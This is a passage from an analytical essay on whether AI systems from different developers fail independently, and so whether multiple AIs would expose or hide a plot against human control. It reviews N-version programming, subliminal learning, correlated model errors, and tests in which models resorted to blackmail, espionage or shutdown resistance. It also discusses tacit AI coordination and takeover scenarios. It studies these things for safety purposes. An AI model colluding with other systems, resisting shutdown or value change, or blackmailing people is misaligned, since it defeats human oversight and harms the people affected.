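The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still have been right that a more disciplined process would produce fewer shared faults, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than people often say they did. They concluded that independence failed for this one problem and that nobody should assume it when calculating the safety of a critical system, but not that N-version programming was useless.

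### Inputs that are hard for everyone

How can people who never speak to each other make the same mistakes? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that needs no contact between the teams and no common training. Some inputs are simply harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random, with no connection between them. On input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

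chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the first term, (average of θ)². That happens only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers are kept completely apart.

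Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two coins each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would come up tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes it a little more likely that the condition favours tails.

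The gap in that example is small, but it can be very large when failures are rare. In another of their examples, every programmer handles about 99% of inputs correctly, no more than a tenth of programmers fail on any of the rest, and an average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it actually takes seventeen. If more than half of all programmers would fail on some input, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

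The reasoning about inputs also applies to situations in which AI systems might receive an offer to conspire. Some offers would tempt hardly any system, and some might tempt nearly all of them, even if the systems had only the ability to see their own interest in common. If all the systems would stay silent in the same 5% of situations, the chance of exposure can't exceed 95%, however many systems there are. The beta-binomial calculation is a version of this model in which q varies between situations.

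Systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for another. Suppose instead that the second coin has the opposite bias, so that its chance of tails is 0.6 when the first coin's is 0.4, and 0.4 when the first coin's is 0.6. The probability of two tails is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 expected under independence. Drexler's proposal to give AI systems different roles and information relies on this kind of deliberate difference. It could work, but someone has to know where each system is weak and choose a partner that is strong there.

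### Programs written by AI systems

Hiring several teams of programmers was too expensive for most projects. AI systems have removed that obstacle, and two groups have recently tested whether programs written by different models fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger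 than the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake. Among pairs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That improvement is less impressive than it looks because a single very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but it did little about the shared geometric mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

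In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. They had several programs vote on each answer and measured the resulting improvement as a share of what fully independent failures would bring. The share was 44% with five programs, but 24% when all five came from the same model. The most complementary pair of models reached 69%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the wording of the request hardly helped. Using different models clearly helps, but no combination of models did better than the best single model alone.

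Failures also seemed to coincide more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Much of the difference arises because the overlap score rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary ones. A tendency to fail together on edge cases would be worrying, because an opportunity to seize power would also be an unusual situation.

Most of the twelve models were small or outdated when the study came out, and the stronger ones had less in common with the rest. Both studies also concern unintentional programming mistakes. Models' willingness to keep quiet about a plot might vary either more or less than their understanding of geometry.

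### Evidence about very rare failures

Building AI systems separately doesn't guarantee that their behavior will be statistically independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) make the same point about separate programming teams in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They add that when failures are very rare, no feasible amount of testing can establish that they are independent.

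Suppose a single program fails once in 100,000 hours. If two of these programs were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Now suppose they share a rare fault and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. An engineer who ran both for a hundred years would probably never see a joint failure, and might well conclude that they were independent. As in 1986, tests can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to observe, but they can't confirm it when joint failures are so rare that the tests would probably miss them.

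The most useful test for AI systems would measure their joint behaviour directly, without assuming independence. Developers could put the same simulated offer to all twenty systems and count how often none of them reports it. If that never happens in 3,000 varied offers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for offers of that kind is below one in a thousand. This evidence would be valuable and is feasible to collect, but it covers only offers like those in the test, and a system that recognised the test might report the simulated plot but not a real one.

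Beyond that range, the case for independence has to come from knowing what causes the failures. Engineers who treat two computers as independent usually lack billions of hours of testing too, so they rely on separate power supplies, separate housings and electrical isolation, which remove the known ways for one physical fault to hit both machines. Even then, Butler and Finelli call the assumption reasonable but not provable, and they don't extend it to design flaws. A comparable argument for AI would have to identify what makes a model willing to join a plot or keep quiet about one, and show that those causes differ between developers.

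## Why separately built systems may turn out alike

A model's willingness to join a plot probably comes from its training, so a bank that wants independent reviewers needs models from developers who train them differently. In 2020 Hubinger argued that most developers would train their models in similar ways. He thought the similarity of advanced systems mattered more than how fast they arrived. He also found it quite plausible that progress would be slow and many organisations would compete, but that their systems would still have basically the same structure and alignment. If so, premises 1 and 2 of the claim would be true, but premise 4, independence, would be false.

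### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can afford to train one can also afford to run many copies, and has little reason to train a separate model for each job. Hubinger thinks the same would apply in Drexler's world of specialised services, because developers would make most of the services by fine-tuning a model they already had.

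Other organisations would usually find it cheaper to license that model than to train one. Some would compete anyway, such as a government that did not want its security to depend on another country's AI. But a failed training run is so expensive that the cautious choice is to copy what has already worked. Developers would also use each system to help build the next, and Hubinger expected the new system to be about as well aligned as the old one. Bolder developers would appear once training became cheap, but by then their systems would be too far behind the best to be very dangerous.

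The history of technology offers some support. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's essay pointed out that Second World War fighter planes were much alike, whichever country built them, because designs that compete for the same job tend to converge. Another replied that the Manhattan Project built two different kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better. Developers unsure how to build a safe AI system may hedge in the same way.

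Hubinger inferred that aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist at the same time, so people could not count on good AIs to restrain bad ones. He thought systems that shared a structure, and perhaps nearly all their weights, could easily cooperate. He also expected few warning shots (failures serious enough to alert people and small enough to recover from), because deceptive systems with the same aims could all wait for the best moment. The alignment of the first advanced system would matter a great deal even if progress were slow, since later systems would resemble it.

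### Alike in what respect?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that "homogeneous" means little until somebody says in what respect. At least four respects matter here:

- *Algorithm*: the design of the network and the method of training it.
- *Data*: the material the developer trained it on.
- *Goals*: what the system ends up pursuing, which includes the task its user sets and any aim that training left behind.
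- *Owner*: who runs the system and can correct it or switch it off.

Systems can match in some of these ways and differ in others. If two rival banks fine-tuned the same model on their own records, their systems would have different owners and tasks, but the same algorithm and nearly all the same data. Two other companies might train separate models by similar methods on similar web pages, and those models would have no weights in common.

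Shah expected AI systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data. He argued that Hubinger's economic reasons support shared algorithms, but that Hubinger's conclusion is about alignment, which probably depends a good deal on fine-tuning. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for many different tasks. Shah did expect systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would work to make them all safe. That gives no reason to think that misaligned systems would share a goal.

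Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because once a system is general enough to do all the tasks people want, fine-tuning only selects which one it does. Fine-tuning the system for tax law instead of chemistry would not change whether it tries to do what people ask or has some other aim. When someone else suggested that a second developer might skimp on alignment work that didn't improve performance, Hubinger replied that every developer would want an aligned system and would find it easiest to copy the first developer's method.

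Later evidence favours Shah's view of the power of fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites Betley and colleagues' finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code becomes misaligned in areas far from programming. So two systems with the same base model can differ in alignment because their owners fine-tuned them differently. This makes it less likely that all systems go wrong together, but it also gives each owner another way to make its own system go wrong.

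Shah also thought that the argument for easy cooperation would apply to people, who are built almost alike and grow up in fairly similar surroundings but still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can have opposed interests if their preferences are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, if two copies of a trading agent each want the money in their own account, they have a reason to fight over it even though they share the same weights.

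Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have indexical preferences, at least where they served people who had them. But he expected the systems to be much more alike than people are, and to cooperate effectively even over those preferences. His main point about bargaining was that aligned systems would never have to bargain with misaligned ones, because the two would not coexist. This doesn't answer Shah's example, because misaligned copies would still have to divide whatever they took, and Hubinger didn't explain in detail how they would do it.

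Shah and Hubinger never settled their underlying disagreement. Shah asked how the systems Hubinger had in mind would differ from GPT-3, and guessed that they would be *mesa-optimisers*, models that acquire an objective of their own in training and search for ways to achieve it. Hubinger said that this was about right but that he felt quite uncertain. They had argued about mesa-optimisers before and did not reopen the question. Shah then asked why, even if the systems were mesa-optimisers, their misaligned goals would be the same. Hubinger replied that copies of a model trivially share its goals, that fine-tuning mostly preserves an existing goal, and that a misaligned system could shape its successors. He added that similar training would tend to produce similar goals even in models with no weights in common, because it favours the same simple stand-ins for what people want.

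Only the last reason applies to rival companies that train their own models from scratch. The other reasons depend on how many companies do this and how much passes from one model to another.

### How many models the industry trains

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, about half as many as it estimates GPT-4 took. Twelve developers made these models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic making 19 of the 33. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately. Some of its estimates are speculative, and it lists another 22 models that may also have reached that threshold.

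A broader count gives a similar result. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, covers 95 notable models released in 2025. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, together about half of the total. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an interface that lets other companies send requests to the model without having its weights. This was the most common form of release, and it is the licensing that Hubinger expected.

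But he seems to have underestimated how many organisations would train their own systems. Several of these systems are also close in ability, as premise 1 requires. The Stanford HAI survey reports scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, likewise finds that leadership in language models has changed hands repeatedly, although the inputs are strongly concentrated.

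Outsiders can't easily check whether these companies copied each other's methods, as Hubinger predicted they would. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets. This secrecy makes exact copying harder, but it also prevents outsiders from confirming that two companies' methods differ.

The companies share hardware, too. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An outage or a break-in at a shared cloud company could therefore disable or expose rival developers' systems at the same time. Such a common-cause failure would not give the systems a shared aim.

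Use is even more concentrated than development. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the AI assistant market in May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The three accounted for 89% of the time people spent in such apps. ChatGPT alone had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, all served by copies of a small number of models. These figures describe consumer apps, though, and the agents that companies run for themselves could be spread differently.

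### Many products from a few open bases

Smaller companies that want their own model usually start from an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted the fine-tuned versions and other adaptations of these models posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the new ones in February 2026, 69% were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama models. A customer could buy from ten small suppliers and find that seven of the products were built on Qwen.

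Those seven might not share weights, because Qwen is a family of separate models in many sizes, with 66 in the Qwen3 generation alone. The most popular family also changes quickly. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024, and Llama's peaked at 44% that August, so products of different ages may well have different base models.

Other measures look less lopsided. Lambert and Brand also report that in January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of the paid open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that concentration in the use of open models fell steeply from early 2024. However, it covers open models of every kind, while Lambert and Brand count only language models, and its data end in August 2025, before much of Qwen's rise.

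The count of fine-tuned versions relies on people labelling the base model they used, and it leaves out models with five or fewer downloads and models that companies adapt privately. Even so, it is good evidence for Hubinger's expectation that most new AI products would be adaptations of existing models.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also copy from a model without its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called *distillation*. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

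Some developers apparently distill their rivals' models as well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and neither complaint shows how much the copying changed the resulting models.

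At a thousand tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), sixteen million copied exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of the largest training sets, which run to tens of trillions of tokens. The copied text could still have a large effect if a developer used it in fine-tuning, which takes much less data and does much to shape how a model behaves.

Imitation of this sort mostly passes on what is visible in the answers, such as skills, style and habits of refusal. A hidden willingness to conspire might never appear in them. But in some conditions a system can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, so developers who filter the answers may not keep out everything dangerous.

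### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In the usual experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and train a "student", which starts as another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about owls, yet it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

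Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. Whatever makes the teacher favour owls also slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to produce the same numbers changes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to favour owls too. A model that started with different weights may connect owls and numbers differently, so the same training should have little effect on which animals it favours. Other researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms, and the question is still open.

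How strong the effect is depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student that could adjust all its weights named the cat 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, which is a cheap and common way to fine-tune, the student named the cat 87% of the time. They had thought that restricting the changes might weaken the effect, but it strengthened it.

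Skills can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A second copy of that model trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests and got better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher. Nvidia's Nemotron, a student from another model family, scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

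*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between model families. It tested whether training on number lists could pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers from a Qwen model to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, or from OLMo to Qwen. After training on lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for tigers, the OLMo student named the tiger 6.2% of the time, down from 11.3% beforehand.

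The limit is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose histories they could compare exactly. They measured how much more likely each student became to name the teacher's favourite animal, compared with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
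|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control, so some transfer occurred in every row. It was much weaker without a shared model. For the main family tested, the strongest results between different models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general command of language.

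When Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not just on its text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage over pairs of different models. Companies often distil their own models this way, but a rival that buys answers through a public service normally gets only the text. Part of the effect may also be less hidden than it seems. In one test with different models, almost nothing passed from teacher to student after the experimenters removed animal names from the list of tokens the student learned from.

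Preferences can pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. An AI judge removed any answer that seemed to hint at the preference, but student models from other families still picked it up from the remaining answers. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. The preference therefore probably spread because the filtering was imperfect rather than through a hidden channel, but a developer that trains on a rival's answers would have the same difficulty filtering them.

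Nearly all these experiments studied harmless preferences, such as a fondness for owls, and a willingness to deceive people may transfer more or less easily. If it transfers in the same way, the risk of hidden transfer is greatest between models that share a base, such as one company's successive fine-tuned versions or products built on the same open model.

### AI systems that build their successors

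Hubinger's expectation that AI would help build its successors has come true. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or over 90% according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's internal test of research judgement, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

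A model can write code for its successor without passing on its goals. If Claude writes a program that moves data between computers, the next model will not acquire Claude's goals from it. Goals could pass on more directly when a model writes training examples, chooses which ones to keep or scores another model's answers. A misaligned model could also use its coding work to influence its successor on purpose. The share of code a model writes therefore indicates its opportunity to affect the next model, not how much the next model inherits. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that if AI systems came to improve themselves without people, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

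This kind of inheritance happens mainly within a company. A bad trait could pass to every later Claude model without affecting Google's, unless Google trained on Claude's outputs or relied on Claude to build its systems. Buying from several developers that train their own models therefore gives some protection against an inherited fault, and much more than buying several products built on the same model. But developers that share no weights could still separately produce the same bad goal, because they use similar methods and data. Models from different companies already make many of the same ordinary mistakes. Hubinger and Shah never agreed on whether such models would also share a goal that sets them against people.

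## Measured similarity between current models

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, looking only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

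Being made by the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. The regression on the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies would agree about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if each were one standard deviation less accurate. This limits how well several of the best models can catch each other's mistakes.

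The comparison with chance overstates the similarity, though, because it treats all wrong options as equally tempting. People who write tests often include one wrong answer that looks right, and unrelated test-takers would tend to choose it too. Accurate models could also agree more because the few questions they get wrong are unusually misleading or have errors in the answer key.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, checked part of this explanation. They used a score that allows for the agreement accuracy alone would produce:

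similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so the score counts only agreement beyond what would be expected from independent models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

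In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A bank that used the large Qwen model to review the small one's work would have too much confidence in that work.

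The models in both studies are well out of date. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best available in June 2026 but have since been overtaken. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen's best estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%, so the pairwise measurements underestimated how often the whole group fails. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some of them may be marking errors, because a program marked the answers against a key.

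### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work reports for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

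The figure of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters share the outcome, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people know nothing and each picks a random probability between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast has a variance of 1/12, so

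correlation of errors = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Pure guesswork would therefore produce almost as high a correlation as the three models did. The models' forecasts were better than guesswork and may well be alike, but this correlation can't show that they are. The human range can be compared with the models' result only if the earlier researchers calculated errors in the same way.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the same website tended to be wrong about the same topics as the models, although Spiro could compare only five topics.

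*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the November 2026 study of rough numerical estimates, handles a similar problem better. Its 15 models all overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed that tendency, the average errors of different models on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

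Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers. Thirty answers from one model, which correlated with one another at 0.91, were equivalent to 1.10. Using different models helped, but no mixture of them beat the most accurate single model. These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026.

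### How much a different developer helps

When one model checks another, the dangerous case is that both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a proportion p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both accept a false claim = p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general version of this formula to study 15 open models from five families, each a set of related models from one developer. It compares the families using two kinds of *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. The table gives its results alongside Chen's for a smaller group of 15 models.

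| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accept, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accept, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Chen, error correlation, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
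| Chen, error correlation, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A checker from another family consistently had less correlated errors, but the pair accepted nearly as many false claims as a pair from the same family. Joint acceptance depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. The same arithmetic would apply to models that keep quiet about a plot, although nobody knows how correlated their silence would be. Making each model more trustworthy could help more than buying from a second company.

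Some pairs of models may be much more independent than average. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, while eight other models correlated with each other at 0.90 on average. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be as high as 0.36. Even then, they would be more independent than most pairs, if the result holds on other tasks.

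A buyer might find such pairs by comparing what models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share patterns compress better as a pair. After allowing for the length of the answers and the characters in them, they found that models with fewer shared patterns were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. The correlation was modest, at −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for sharing fewer patterns gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

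The method works only from finished answers, so it can't identify which differences in training matter. To find that out, researchers have to train the models themselves. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) did this on a small scale for the insurer Munich Re in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several kinds of model on the same data and found that similar algorithms made similar errors. Among programs that classify images, two methods based on decision trees had highly correlated errors, while a simpler method had only weak to moderate correlations with the rest. They also fine-tuned language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on one set of financial news. Correlations were more widespread among these than among the image programs, which they attributed to the language models' similar design. But other developers had already trained these language models, perhaps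 on overlapping data, so the result supports Hubinger's concern about shared methods only in a general way.

### Questions with no right answer

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and used a program to score how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

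Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such a program will rate any two answers to the same request as similar, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. The river metaphor also appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. Neither study asked people to write the same metaphors, and people might have chosen the river too.

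Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared agreement between models with agreement between people. They asked models to pick out passages from 120 web documents that readers had already highlighted for their own purposes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, agreed about five times as strongly as two readers did. Pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as strongly as pairs from 2024. The readers had different reasons for highlighting, while the models were following an instruction, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. That difference doesn't explain why newer models agree more than older ones.

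A shared taste in metaphors is harmless, but systems that make the same arbitrary choices can predict each other, which could make tacit coordination easier. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as the name of a tree. In 28 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, so two models that needed to agree on a password without communicating would have a good first guess. The models weren't trying to match each other, though, and might match more or less often if they were. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, but the fifth generation of Claude reversed this trend.

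### Shared errors and shared goals

Shared errors count against premise 4, independence, but they don't show that the models have the same goals. Two chess players can miss the same move while trying to beat each other. Testing premise 3, that the systems have different goals, requires evidence about their preferences.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as rival government policies, and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar valuations, including models from different developers. The paper suggests this is because developers train on overlapping data, but it did not test this by varying the data. The models were from GPT-4o's generation or earlier.

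Whether such convergence is dangerous depends on what the models converge on. The more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, although a few were not. If all AI systems opposed this, premise 3 would be false and people would be safer. But the more capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which could give many systems a common reason to resist correction.

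GPT-4o's choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A second model with the same preference would look similar in the data, but each model would put itself first. Shah thought this kind of indexical preference could set identical systems against each other. However, GPT-4o also valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people, and systems that shared that preference might side with each other.

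Other work finds clear differences between companies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflicted. In one, a user about to address a company's board wanted a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve costs. The model had to choose between doing as asked and giving sound business advice. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency.

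These results are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because models may largely agree on which outcomes are good but still rank two good things differently when they conflict. Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to force such conflicts, so the amount of disagreement they found is not typical of everyday use. *Value Portrait* (2025) measured ten basic human values and found similar patterns across models, with a few exceptions, but larger models had more distinct preferences among the values.

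Zhang and colleagues also found a possible reason why models from a single company might misbehave in the same way. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. All five appeared to break the rules, or came close enough to leave doubt, on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where the five models disagreed most. Many of the shared failures came from contradictions in the rules. Different companies write different rules, so their models would not necessarily share these failures.

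All these measurements depend on how the experimenter asks. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put the same 18 moral dilemmas to eight models in a second language, and each model changed its answer on two to six of them. A goal stable enough to motivate a plot against people should not depend on the language of the question. The studies give premise 3 some support as a statement about companies' differing priorities, but they don't establish whether current models have lasting goals of their own, or whether those goals would conflict.

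### Behaviour in the same misconduct test

Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces where harmful acts would help them reach their goals. According to its account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from different developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic took this consistency as a sign that the risk doesn't come from one company's methods.

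This is the best evidence that separately trained models share a disposition to misbehave, and it counts against premise 4 but not premise 3. A model that blackmails an executive to protect its own project has no reason to help another model blackmail someone else. A hundred such models could do a great deal of damage in the same week without a common aim.

A different test found more variation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted, but most of the results for twelve others could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A company choosing among these models could have avoided this fault by switching supplier,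 as defenders of diversity would hope.

Both tests compare models' overall behavior, which is not enough to establish independence. Two models that each resort to blackmail in 1% of situations might do so in the same situations or in different ones. Finding out requires testing both models on the same large set of varied situations and counting how often both misbehave in the same situation.

None of the studies described here did this for rare, high-stakes misbehaviour, such as helping another system escape human control. Correlations from mathematics problems and trivia can't substitute for such a study, because a model usually gets those wrong through lack of knowledge or skill, while a model that joined a plot might fully understand what it was doing.

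## Whether AIs with different goals would ally against humans

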